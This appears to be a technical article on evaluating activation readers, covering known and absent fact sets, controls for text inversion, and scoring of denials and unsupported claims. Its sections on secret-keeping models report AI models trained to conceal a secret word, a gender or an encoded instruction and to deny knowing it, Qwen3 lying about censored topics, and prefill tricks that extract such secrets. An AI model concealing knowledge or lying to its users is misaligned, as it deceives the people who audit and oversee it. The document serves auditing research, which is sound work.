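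Say there are 100 invented people, and the trained model knows the currency of the home country for 90 of them. The experimenter drops the other ten, because a wrong answer about them could come from not knowing the currency. On the taxi question, the trained model is right for 45 of the 90, or 50%. The untrained copy has never encountered these people, but it is right for nine of them, or 10%, by going on surnames or naming common currencies. The score for use is the difference:

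50% − 10% = 40 percentage points

This describes the whole set. To decide whether the model uses the fact about Maria Silva in particular, the experimenter can write ten versions of the taxi question and require, for instance, that the trained model answer "yen" at least nine times and the untrained copy at most twice.

The choice of attribute affects how much a right answer reveals. Only Japan uses the yen, so "yen" points to one country. About 20 countries use the euro, so a model that wrongly places an Italian in Spain would still get her currency right.

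Balesni and colleagues ran a very similar experiment. They trained Llama 3 8B on 17 small sets of facts, each linking invented people to something real, such as a country of birth or a favorite programming language. They then asked for a fact about the real thing, such as the year a person's favorite language came out, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It correctly answered over 99% of questions about the invented link and about 65% of questions about the real fact, but only about 20% of questions that needed both. It would have scored about 64% on these if it had always combined the facts it knew, so it succeeded in roughly a third of those cases.

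The result was worse when both facts were invented, such as the name of a person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. All four models in that experiment, including GPT-4o, could recall each fact separately, but they did no better than chance at combining them without written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model learns the spouse's name in a form that lets it say the name but may not let it look up the next fact.

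A correct immediate answer to a two-step question is therefore strong evidence that the model has the fact in usable form, but the model will also answer incorrectly for many facts it can use.

Many of them would pass if the model could reason in writing, but it would then probably write "Maria Silva comes from Japan" before answering "the yen", which also answers the direct question. This is fine for a fact that the model readily states, since the test only needs to show that the model can use it. If the model conceals the fact, it may reveal it in the written steps or refuse to write them. It makes sense to run the test both with and without written reasoning and report the results separately.

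### How a model can pass without using the fact

Comparing the trained model with the untrained copy corrects for what the model could have guessed before training, which can be a lot. Some of the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as a claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS. Because these claims were plausible, the original Llama 3.3 70B already gave many answers that fitted them. The trained model could therefore have scored high even if the training had no effect.

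It doesn't correct for shortcuts that the training itself creates. If one biography mentions that Maria Silva keeps some yen in a drawer for visits home, the model can learn to connect her name with "yen" without using the fact that she comes from Japan. When Balesni and colleagues always put the two invented facts about a person in the same document, Llama began to answer some combined questions correctly, possibly because it had learned to connect the person directly with the city. The experimenter should therefore search the training documents for the answer to every use question and remove it.

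Facts about real people are harder to control. A model that names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have first identified the performer as John Lennon, or it may have been trained on many web pages that link the song to Ono. According to research that Balesni and colleagues cite, memorized answers explain much, but not all, of the success on questions like this. There is also no copy of the model trained without text about Lennon, so the experimenter has no baseline score to subtract.

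A further control is to train another copy of the model on a different fact. If that copy learns that Maria Silva comes from Norway, it should say that she pays for the taxi in kroner. A habit of the model, her surname or a badly worded question would push both copies toward the same answer, so a difference between their answers is hard to explain except by the different facts they learned. This requires a second round of training, but I expect it to be worthwhile for a small set of important items.

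### Models that use a secret and deny having it

The clearest cases of a model using a fact it won't state are models that researchers trained to keep secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three families of these models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. A Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. A side-constraint model receives an ordinary request and a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. It follows both but doesn't reveal what the encoded one says. A user-gender model answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another copy, a man) and denies knowing the user's gender.

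The training conversations never include the Taboo word or any statement of the user's gender, so the models had to infer both from the hints and advice they learned to give. Cywiński and colleagues also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat for these two families. They hadn't done this in an earlier draft, and the narrow training left such strong traces in the Taboo models' activations that the secret was unrealistically easy to read. Anyone who trains facts into a model to test a reader could run into the same problem.

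To confirm that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave each family of models a task that requires the secret. They compared the results with those of the original model, both with and without the secret in its prompt.

| Family | Test of use | Original model with the secret in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Think of any word and give a hint about it | The prompt names the word |
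| Side constraint | Follow 20 encoded instructions that were not in the training data | The instruction is in plain text |
| User gender | Answer 400 questions with two options, one right for women and one for men | Each question begins by stating the user's gender |

All three families scored far above the original models and about as high as the models that had the secret in the prompt. The gender test is the most convincing. One question asks whether the user's recommended daily iron intake is above 15 mg or around 8 mg. The answer depends on gender, but the question doesn't mention it. The right answers differ between the female and male copies, so a fixed preference for certain options can't give both a high score. Some questions are hardly indirect, though, such as one about the user's sex chromosomes. The Taboo test is weaker because the model learned to give hints in training. It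 shows that the model has learned the right word, but not that it can use the word for anything other than hints.

There is also behavioral evidence that the denials are only a trained habit. When Cywiński and colleagues started the model's reply with words like "My secret is:", the model often completed the sentence truthfully. A small auditing model shown the result named the user's gender correctly 95% of the time and scored 96 out of 100 on the side constraint. On Taboo, the same method worked only 4% of the time.

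### How activation oracles did on the secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on these models. They took activations from prompts that demand the secret, to which the models give harmless replies, and asked the oracle one question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" They compared its answers with the best results Cywiński and colleagues had obtained from other interpretability methods. Those methods turn activations into lists of words or labeled features, which an auditing model then interprets.

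| Secret | Activation oracle | Best interpretability baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | 21% | 4% |
| Side constraint | 59% | 52% |
| User gender | about 97% | 87% |

The scores in the three rows can't be interpreted the same way. Guessing the gender is right 50% of the time, so correcting for guessing changes the last row to 0.94 against 0.74. For the side constraint, the prompt contains the encoded instruction. The original Llama model can decode some Base64, and the oracle is a further-trained copy of it, so the oracle might succeed by text inversion, that is, by recovering the encoded text from the activations and decoding it itself.

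Text inversion can't produce the Taboo word, because the word is not in the prompt, so 21% is the most informative of the oracle's scores, although it is also the lowest. The comparison with 4% is slightly imprecise, because the baseline is an average over three Taboo models and Karvonen and colleagues describe a set of 20. The oracle did noticeably better on Taboo with the single activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn than with activations from the whole prompt. For an oracle trained only on the LatentQA questions, switching to the single activation raised the score from 4.4% to 21.6%.

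The low score probably does not mean in every case that the oracle missed a word that was there. Cywiński and colleagues also tried the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the model into the tokens it would predict at that point. Using these tokens, the auditing model found the Taboo word 84% of the time when the target model was giving hints, but only 4% of the time when the target model was asked directly for the word. Their explanation is that a model can refuse without calling up the word at all.

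An experimenter can get around this by reading activations while the model is using the fact, but the model's text then contains hints. The auditing model guessed the word 42% of the time from the hints alone. A reader tested this way should get credit only for how much it improves on a text-only score.

### Facts the model cannot report

A secret-keeping model could state its secret if training hadn't taught it to refuse. Other information may influence a model's predictions without the model being able to report it at all. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for such information in Qwen3-8B. They chose three attributes that should help a model predict the next word but that an assistant has little reason to learn to talk about:

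- the age group of a blog's author (901 posts, three groups)
- the period in which someone wrote a passage of prose (996 excerpts from 1700 to 1920, three periods)
- the native language of an essay's writer (849 essays in English, nine languages)

The researchers removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. They asked Qwen3-8B for each attribute in 32 wordings, once with the document in the prompt and once with only an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations at four to eight points in the document. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

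This result suggests that direct questions can miss information that a reader correctly reports, even though the descriptions come from Qwen's own processing of the same text. A single badly phrased question is unlikely to explain the result, because the test used 32 wordings.

But the evidence is weaker in one respect than for the secret-keeping models, because the right answers come from the document collections, and Bazzani and Mossing did not test whether Qwen uses a writer's native language for anything. The NLA may also have contributed knowledge of its own. Before its main training, it learned to imitate descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote after reading the text, so it may have picked up some of Claude's skill at inferring a writer's background. Qwen also received eight samples of the description for each point in the document, which gave it many chances to find a clue.

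The result also depends on the target model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from reading the documents alone, so these attributes would not work as a test of unreportable knowledge in Opus. Testing a stronger model requires attributes that it can't reliably name.

Another test by Bazzani and Mossing does establish use, by removing information and checking whether the answer changes. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, the mark had influenced it; if it gave the same wrong answer either way, the mark had not. They asked each version five times and kept only cases where at least four of the five answers agreed. The test needs no untrained copy of the model, but it only works for information that the experimenter can remove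 from the prompt.

Work unrelated to activation readers also provides evidence that direct questions miss stored facts. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill gaps in an incomplete list of facts so that a separate, unchanged model could answer a question from the completed list. According to a judge model, over 80% of the added facts were true and did not follow from the list. More than half were facts that direct prompting had failed to elicit. The training may have changed what the models could recall, so these results do not cleanly measure what the models knew beforehand.

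### What happens to the reader's score

Combining direct questions with tests of use gives four possible results for each fact.

| | Passes the test of use | Fails the test of use |
|---|---|---|
| **States the fact when asked** | Known | Recited, but perhaps not usable |
| **Does not state it when asked** | Known, but concealed or unreportable | No evidence of knowledge, which is not yet evidence of absence |

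Facts in the top right cell can stay in the known set if the reader is meant to report what the model can say, but the experimenter should score them separately. The bottom left cell matters more. A model that denies knowing the user's gender will do so however the question is worded. An experimenter who relies on direct questions will take this consistency as good evidence that the model doesn't know, mark the item as absent, and count a reader's correct answer of "female" as an unsupported claim.

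Suppose a set contains 100 facts that the model states and uses, 50 that it uses but denies, and 100 that it lacks. A reader correctly names 60 of the first group and 40 of the second, makes 10 claims about the third, and denies everything else. A more conservative reader gives the same answers for the first and third groups but denies all 50 facts in the second.

| Answer key | Reader | Recall | Precision |
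|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions only | Finds 40 concealed facts | 60/100 = 60% | 60/110 = 55% |
| Direct questions only | Denies all concealed facts | 60/100 = 60% | 60/70 = 86% |
| With tests of use | Finds 40 concealed facts | 100/150 = 67% | 100/110 = 91% |
| With tests of use | Denies all concealed facts | 60/150 = 40% | 60/70 = 86% |

When the test uses only direct questions, the more cautious reader appears to be better, because the answer key marks it correct for repeating the model's denials. The other reader's precision drops by 31 points because it finds facts that the model denies knowing, which are the kind of facts people build activation readers to find.

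## Building the set of facts the model lacks, and controlling for what the reader knows

A fact that the target model neither states nor uses is only a candidate for the absent set, because the model may have stored it in a form that none of the questions brought out. Absent items are worth the extra work because a test containing only facts the target model knows hides one kind of error. A reader could ignore the activations, answer every question on such a test from its own memory and still get a perfect score. Most readers are copies of the target model, so they have much the same memory. An invented answer such as "sushi" for Maria Silva would be marked wrong. But a claim that is true of the world and unknown to the target model counts as an error only if the set includes items on which the reader should deny knowledge.

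### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

Calderon and colleagues provide the best evidence against the easiest way to collect absent items, which is to take every question that the model gets wrong. Besides their four-question test of whether a model knows a fact, they test whether it has encoded the fact, meaning that the model can reproduce the fact in a setting close to its training. They give the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer, and the model either continues the sentence or answers a question about the fact. The passages have a median length of 100 words and never contain the answer. The model counts as encoding the fact if more than half of its gradable responses to either task are right.

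The benchmark has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: two for encoding, four for knowing and four in multiple-choice form. Thirteen models answered each question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, giving about 4.5 million responses. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and 11% or 12% with it.

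If a model encodes 95 out of 100 facts but reliably answers questions about only 70, an experimenter who marks the other 30 as absent is wrong about at least 25 of them. If an activation reader then correctly reports ten of those 25, the experimenter will score all ten as unsupported claims.

This mistake is most likely with obscure facts, which are a tempting source of absent items. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

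Wrong answers are somewhat better evidence that a model lacks a fact in the small open models that researchers usually test readers on. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at its smallest size (1B) and 23% at its largest (27B). But even Gemma 3 models encoded up to 40% of the facts without recalling them when they answered without reasoning.

The screen for absent facts should therefore give the model every chance to succeed, whereas the test for known facts should be strict. Reasoning should be on, because in models built for it, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Multiple-choice questions also help. GPT-5 recalled 74% of facts when open questions reversed them, against 83% when they didn't, but in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for nearly all of the models. A fact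 doesn't belong in the absent set if the model does better than guessing on any of these tests, when completing a passage that leads up to the answer, or on a test of whether it can use the fact. If the model also fails the strict test for known facts, the fact belongs in neither set.

Even a generous screen can't prove that a model lacks a fact. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding tasks may miss facts that a model has stored. So the experimenter also needs a reason, based on how the model was trained, to think that it never learned the fact.

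### Where absent facts can come from

Invented people are the simplest source of facts the model lacks. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) made up characters with names like Thexyx Wyryx, whom no model can have read about. However, a reader may deny knowledge of such a person because the name looks made up, but still invent foods for people with ordinary names. If the invented name is ordinary, the target model may already associate it with certain attributes. It probably associates "Mohammad Aziz" with Pakistan, for example, so a reader that answers "Pakistan" may be correctly reporting that association. Asking the target model to guess each person's attributes before running the reader will show which attributes are affected.

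Events that happened after the target model's training data ends are another source. These are real facts, so the questions can look exactly like those in the known set. But the developer's stated cutoff date may be imprecise, and the model may give the expected answer just because it is plausible, as with the claim about Indonesia and BRICS in the tests by Slocum and colleagues. The reader's own training cutoff also matters. A reader copied from the target model won't know about the event either, so the test only measures how often it invents things. If a newer reader knows about the event, the test also measures whether it reports its own knowledge as the target's. Li and colleagues suggest using training cutoffs for the opposite purpose, to find facts that the target model knows and the reader doesn't.

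The best source of absent items is a copy of the target model that hasn't been trained on the fact. The experimenter runs "My name is Maria Silva" through both the model that learned the biographies and the original, and asks the reader the same question each time. Because the prompt and question are identical, the reader can't use the wording to decide when to deny knowledge of the fact. Besides the fact itself, the models differ in that only one has had extra training. To remove that difference, the experimenter can train two copies, each on the biographies of a different half of the people. Every person is then a known item for one copy and an absent item for the other.

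### Right answers from the input text

Absent items expose a reader that makes unsupported claims. Text inversion can instead inflate a reader's score on known items, because the reader can recover the prompt's text from the activations and answer from its own knowledge. If the prompt is about the United States and the question is "What is the currency?", the reader could recover "United States" and supply "dollar" itself. The correct answer would then be no evidence that the target model knows anything about currencies.

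Activation oracles are especially prone to text inversion because more than half of their training consists of predicting nearby text. To limit the problem, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle a single activation in two-thirds of their yes/no training examples, because activations from a whole sentence make many of those tasks solvable by inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* instead uses another language model to divide a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The oracle gets activations from the first part only, and the question should be hard to answer from the words in that part.

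Li and colleagues examined whether standard fact tests can detect text inversion. They used six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country, the company behind a product and the sport an athlete plays. The target models were Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, and each reader was built from the same model it read. One kind of reader was trained on LatentQA questions, and the other was Patchscopes, which needs no training. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the same model received the input text and the question but no activations.

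| What the answering model gets | Llama, average accuracy | Ministral, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (LatentQA reader) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the activations gave the LatentQA reader no advantage over the text-only model. It did better on some kinds of fact, including athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76 for Llama), and worse on others.

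Li and colleagues then showed that the text can be recovered from the activations. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method averaged 0.64 accuracy across the six kinds of fact, compared with 0.61 for the LatentQA reader at the same layer. A good score on these facts therefore can't rule out that the reader works by text inversion, because the reader and the target model both already have them, though the result doesn't prove that the reader works this way.

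In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) separate inversion from question answering. One model reconstructs the text from a single activation without seeing any question, and a second model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. They argue that a reader given both the question and the activation mixes reading the activation with drawing on its own knowledge, so a wrong answer can't be traced to either step. After training that rewarded useful reconstructions, their system scored 0.61 on questions about short texts that Llama had processed, compared with 0.48 for a LatentQA reader and 0.42 for an activation oracle. Text inversion alone can therefore beat readers that answer directly, at least when the questions are about the input. Anyone testing a reader could use such a system as a baseline and credit the reader only for what it gets right that the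 baseline does not.

### PersonaQA

To get around text inversion, a test needs facts that are in the target model's weights but not in the prompt or the reader's memory. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA for this purpose, with 72 invented people who each have six attributes: country, food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained target models on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person, then took activations from the prompt "My name is" followed by the name. The dataset has three versions.

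| Version | Name | Country | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Cricket |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | Skiing |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball |

In the original version, a model can guess many attributes from the name. Shuffling the attributes among the people removes this clue, although a model can still sometimes guess common answers like football by luck. The Fantasy version also prevents these lucky guesses by using made-up answers like "Zephyrball".

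The next table averages the accuracy on Llama over the six attributes.

| Version | Name only, no activations | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA reader got the country right 72% of the time in the original version, but its results on the shuffled version suggest that it wasn't successfully reading the target model. Given activations from a model that had learned the shuffled facts, the reader named the newly learned country 3% of the time and the country from the original version 94% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the reader relied on its own knowledge of names. That is probably right, but the target model had also learned to associate such names with countries before it learned the biographies, so the reader may have picked up this older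 association from the activations. The two explanations can't be separated when the reader and the target come from the same base model.

The Fantasy result is easier to interpret. Li and colleagues checked that the target had learned the facts by having it complete phrases such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". The target's accuracy ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music genres, while an untrained copy scored 0 in every category. Both readers also scored 0, so they missed every fact the target had learned.

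This is a harsh test because the reader would have to produce a word it has never encountered, like "Zephyrball", from activations that the target computed while processing only a name. To find out whether those activations contain the facts, Li and colleagues made a larger version with 200 people and no more than ten possible answers per attribute. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, on activations for 160 of the people and tested them on the other 40. The probes were right 18% to 38% of the time, depending on the attribute, while guessing among ten equally common answers would be right 10% of the time. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the facts, but perhaps not much.

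### When only the reader knows the facts

Li and colleagues next taught the reader about the fantasy world by training a copy of Llama on the biographies before training it to read activations. The target was now the original Llama, which had not been trained on the biographies and lacked all of the facts. A reader that faithfully reported the target's knowledge would score 0.

| Attribute | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
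|---|---|---|
| Country | 24% | 12% |
| Food | 38% | 45% |
| Drink | 34% | 28% |
| Music genre | 42% | 23% |
| Sport | 35% | 26% |
| Board game | 50% | 28% |

All of these correct answers are false positives by construction, but an ordinary accuracy score would have counted them as successes. The table also undercounts the reader's unsupported claims, because it only includes claims that match the biographies. If the reader outputs the wrong invented country for Gravos Brixuna, that claim is also unsupported, since the target has no information about him.

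The researchers also ran the opposite experiment, in which the target knew all 200 people and the reader had learned about only some of them. On people who were new to the reader, the LatentQA reader averaged 24% over the six attributes, compared with 27% in the experiment where only the reader knew the facts. The two experiments differ in more than the target's knowledge, because the reader had learned about the people in only one of them. Still, a reader that relied mainly on the target's knowledge should have done much better when the target knew the facts.

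*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that training a reader on activations from the model it will read, to help it specialize, made it worse. On Taboo models, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Training a reader on text about a fact can lead it to attribute the fact to models that lack it, while training it on activations from a model that has the fact can lead it to miss the fact. A fair test should use a reader that has had neither kind of training.

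### Counting any of 32 answers as correct

The Patchscopes figures have an additional problem. A Patchscopes run inserts the activation into each layer of the reader in turn, which gives 32 answers for a model with 32 layers like Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues followed earlier practice and counted a question as answered if any of these contained the right word. Suppose a reader guesses at random among ten equally likely labels, independently each time. The probability that at least one of its 32 guesses is right is:

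1 − (9/10)³² ≈ 0.97

A reader that knows nothing would then score 97%. Scores in the test where only the reader knew the facts were much lower, between 24% and 50%, because the 32 answers aren't independent. They come from the same model, activation and question, so many will repeat the same wrong answer. Others won't name any of the ten labels. The average score of 37% is close to the 34% that four independent guesses would produce (1 − 0.9⁴).

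Li and colleagues noticed this problem in the shuffled version, where Patchscopes seemed to do well on sports (24%) and board games (27%). They asked an ordinary Llama, given no activations, the same questions as many times as Patchscopes had answered them, and again gave credit if any answer was correct. Llama scored 19% in both categories. Most of the apparent success can come from having many attempts at questions with few common answers.

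The simplest solution is to choose one layer in advance, using separate items, and score one answer per question. If the experimenter keeps all 32 answers, the control runs also need 32 attempts, and any correction for guessing must use the chance of at least one correct guess in 32.

The rule for matching text can also create false hits. Patchscopes got a slightly positive score on PersonaQA-Fantasy with Ministral because a label happened to appear inside a longer word. The rule also puts the text-only baseline at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues looked for the answer only in the first 20 tokens, and a chat model may use that many on an introduction. The baseline's low scores on PersonaQA therefore make the readers look better by comparison than they are.

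### Activation oracles on PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues got a more encouraging result. The original PersonaQA data wasn't public, so they built their own shuffled version with the 100 people described earlier. Their oracles were trained only on activations from the original models and had never seen the biographies. An untrained reader named about 5% of the attributes correctly. Full oracle training raised this to about 14% for the open models, and the figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%.

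These scores are hard to explain unless the oracle reads something from the target model. The prompt contains only a name, so text inversion doesn't help, and because of the shuffling, the name doesn't indicate the answer. The oracle can still guess correctly, but often only three to five of the 100 people share a given answer, so always naming the same food would give a low score. The target models answered over 80% of these questions correctly, but the open-model oracles recovered about one in six of the facts that their targets could state.

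The result doesn't contradict the zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy, because the two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | PersonaQA-Fantasy | Rebuilt PersonaQA-Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Invented words | Real words |
| Reader's training | LatentQA questions, or none for Patchscopes | About a million examples of several kinds |
| Activations | Layers 1 to 15, scores averaged | One layer, halfway through the model |
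| Scoring | Exact label within 20 tokens; any of 32 answers for Patchscopes | One answer, with some synonyms accepted |
| Reader accuracy | 0% | About 14% for open models, 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 |

The reader's training seems to be one important difference. On Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues also trained a reader on LatentQA questions alone, and it did poorly on the rebuilt data. This fits the 4% that Li and colleagues found for their LatentQA reader on shuffled facts. Most of the improvement came from adding the yes/no questions and the task of predicting nearby text. But on Claude Haiku 3.5, every training mixture gave about the same accuracy, so broad training isn't always necessary.

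The vocabulary probably matters too. A reader can produce "pizza" from an activation that only roughly indicates the word, but a rough indication won't help it spell "Zephyrball". None of these studies ran the same oracle on all three versions with the same scoring, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Shuffled real words seem the better choice for testing whether readers can report newly learned facts, as long as the experimenter measures how often the reader is right by chance.

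### Censored topics in Chinese models

With real facts, the reader's own knowledge is much harder to exclude. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried oracles on Qwen3, a Chinese model that knows facts about politically sensitive topics but lies about them or refuses to answer. This looks like an ideal use for an activation reader, because a researcher can ask the oracle whether the model is hiding something, and what, while the model gives a censored reply.

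The oracle is a further-trained copy of Qwen3 and learned the same facts. If its output includes the claim that the model is hiding information about organ harvesting, that claim may come from the activations or from what the oracle learned in training. To tell which, the researchers also ran the oracle without activations and gave an ordinary Qwen the conversation as text, then counted how often each setup detected censorship.

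| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persecution of Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen Square in 1989 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Detention of Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The oracle detected censorship in seven of nine cases without activations and in five of nine with them. Nine cases are too few to show that activations make detection worse, but they do show that the oracle can detect censorship without them. The oracle without activations also revealed censored information more readily. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training the oracle to answer many kinds of questions about hidden information weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen.

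The oracle's claims may well have been true, since Qwen3 does know these facts. On a set of known items they would count as hits, and recall would look good even though the oracle could have produced the same answers without any activations to read. The oracle also told sensitive topics from harmless ones every time, but the topic is in the prompt, so text inversion could easily do the same.

### Control runs

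Each control removes one possible source of a right answer and leaves the rest of the test unchanged. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the work on Qwen3, recommends that all future tests of oracles include a run without activations and use tasks on which text inversion can't help. Four controls are useful for a set of known and absent facts.

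In the **text-only** control, an ordinary copy of the target model gets the prompt and the question. This shows how much a reader could achieve by text inversion and general knowledge. The copy should have as many attempts as the reader and enough room to finish its answer. The reader's question should say "this person" instead of "Maria Silva", so that the reader has to recover the name from the activations.

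One control gives the reader the question with no activations inserted at the placeholders, so its answers come from its own memory and default guesses. Empty placeholders are unlike anything in an oracle's training and may make it behave oddly, so it makes sense to repeat the run with an uninformative vector, such as the average activation over many prompts.

**Activations from another input.** The experimenter gives the reader activations from "My name is Ana Costa" and scores its answers against the facts about both women. If it reads the activations, it should now report Ana Costa's favorite food, and its score on Maria Silva's should drop to chance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of this control for word analogies. The researchers combine the activations of three words into one vector and check whether an NLA's description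 of it mentions the fourth word. In "man is to king as woman is to queen", the description might mention "queen" only because "woman" suggests it. So the researchers also have the NLA describe the third word's activation alone, and they report results separately for analogies where that description never contains the answer.

One control keeps the prompt the same but takes activations from a model that lacks the fact. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an example with Taboo models that share a base model but have different secret words. The researchers gave three of these models the same text, and an NLA trained on the original model produced three different answers. Text inversion can't explain this, because it would have produced the same answer each time.

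A related control keeps the words the same and changes the information the model has. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3 puzzles with a crucial piece of information missing. At the point where they took activations, they replaced the model's words with those it had written when solving the complete puzzle. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing for the incomplete and complete puzzles. This suggests that the oracle relied on the words, although the difference between the puzzles may not have been readable at those tokens.

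Suppose the target model knows the home countries of 100 people, and a reader names 40 of them correctly. The controls might give these results:

| Run | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Activations from the trained model | 40 |
| Text only | 22 |
| No activations | 10 |
| Activations from another person's name | 10 |
| Activations from the original model, same names | 25 |

The reader gets about ten right by naming common countries. Having the right name raises this to about 25, whether or not the target has learned the biographies. The text-only score suggests that most of this gain comes from clues in the names. Only the last 15 correct answers depend on the facts the target learned. The run on the original model also provides 100 absent items, for which the 25 matching answers and every wrong country the reader names are unsupported claims.

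## Scoring the reader: denials, wrong answers and unsupported claims

Many of the reader's answers won't fit the two-by-two table. Given a question about Maria Silva's favorite food, a reader might output "pizza", "sushi", "The model has no information about this person", "I can't tell", "traditional dishes" or nothing. The experimenter needs a scoring rule for each kind of response before the first run.

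| Reader's output | On a known item | On an absent item |
|---|---|---|
| The right fact ("pizza") | Hit | Unsupported claim, even if the fact is true |
| Another specific fact ("sushi") | Miss and unsupported claim | Unsupported claim |
| A denial ("The model has no information about this person") | Miss | Correct denial |
| An abstention ("I can't tell") | Miss, with its own count | Abstention |
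| A vague statement ("traditional dishes") | Miss, with its own count | Vague |
| A refusal, an empty answer or an answer to some other question | Miss, with its own count | No answer |

If the reader writes "pizza or sushi", that counts as two claims, one a hit and the other unsupported. Without this rule, a reader could raise its recall by listing twenty foods for every person.

### A worked example

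Suppose a set has 200 known and 200 absent items, and the reader makes at most one claim about each.

| | Right fact | Wrong or unsupported fact | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 known items | 120 | 30 | 50 |
| 200 absent items | – | 50 | 150 |

Besides recall and precision, the experimenter can compute a disagreement rate, the share of all items on which the reader's output conflicts with the target model's behavior:

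recall = 120 / 200 = 0.60

precision = 120 / (120 + 30 + 50) = 0.60

disagreement rate = (50 + 30 + 50) / 400 = 32.5%

The 50 denials on known items count as misses because each is a claim about the target model that the model's behavior contradicts. Such a denial can mislead an auditor, who may well stop looking after reading that a model has no information about the user's gender. A denial is also poor evidence that the information is missing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that some oracles failed to name a secret word even though a probe could still find it, both in the target model's activations and inside the oracle itself.

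The 30 wrong answers on known items count against both recall and precision, although the disagreement rate counts each of them only once. Counting them against precision penalizes guessing. Suppose the reader guessed on the 50 known items it had denied, and got 5 right. Its recall would rise to 125/200, or 0.63, and its precision would drop to 125/250, or 0.50. If precision ignored wrong answers on known items, it would be 0.71 both before and after, so guessing would raise recall without lowering precision.

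### Why the mix of items matters

Now suppose the set has 1,000 absent items instead of 200, and the reader makes unsupported claims about a quarter of them, as before.

| | 200 known, 200 absent | 200 known, 1,000 absent |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Disagreement rate | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| Share of denials that are correct | 75% | 94% |

As in the earlier example, adding absent items lowers precision but improves the disagreement rate, which is even more misleading. A useless reader that denies everything would have a disagreement rate of 50% on the first set and only 17% on the second, where it would score better than the reader in the example.

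To avoid this problem, the experimenter should report the mix and give the error rate separately for each kind of item, here 40% on known items and 25% on absent ones. Their plain average is 32.5% whatever the mix. Anyone who wants to use the reader elsewhere can then estimate its precision for a different share π of known items:

precision = 0.60π / (0.75π + 0.25(1 − π))

The 0.75 is the share of known items on which the reader makes any claim, right or wrong. Precision is very low when π is small. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a test with a base rate of 1.5% on Pythia-160M, a small open model. If only 1.5% of the items were known, the reader in the example would have a precision of about 3.5%, so nearly all of its claims would be unsupported.

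### Reporting abstentions separately

"The model doesn't know" and "I can't tell" both leave the user without an answer, but only the first can be wrong about the target model. Suppose 20 of the 50 denials on known items and 60 of the 150 on absent items were abstentions instead. Recall and precision stay at 0.60, because neither depends on whether the reader denies or abstains. But only 110 outputs now conflict with the model's behavior (30 denials, 30 wrong answers and 50 unsupported claims). This is 27.5% of all 400 items, or 34% of the 320 on which the reader did not abstain.

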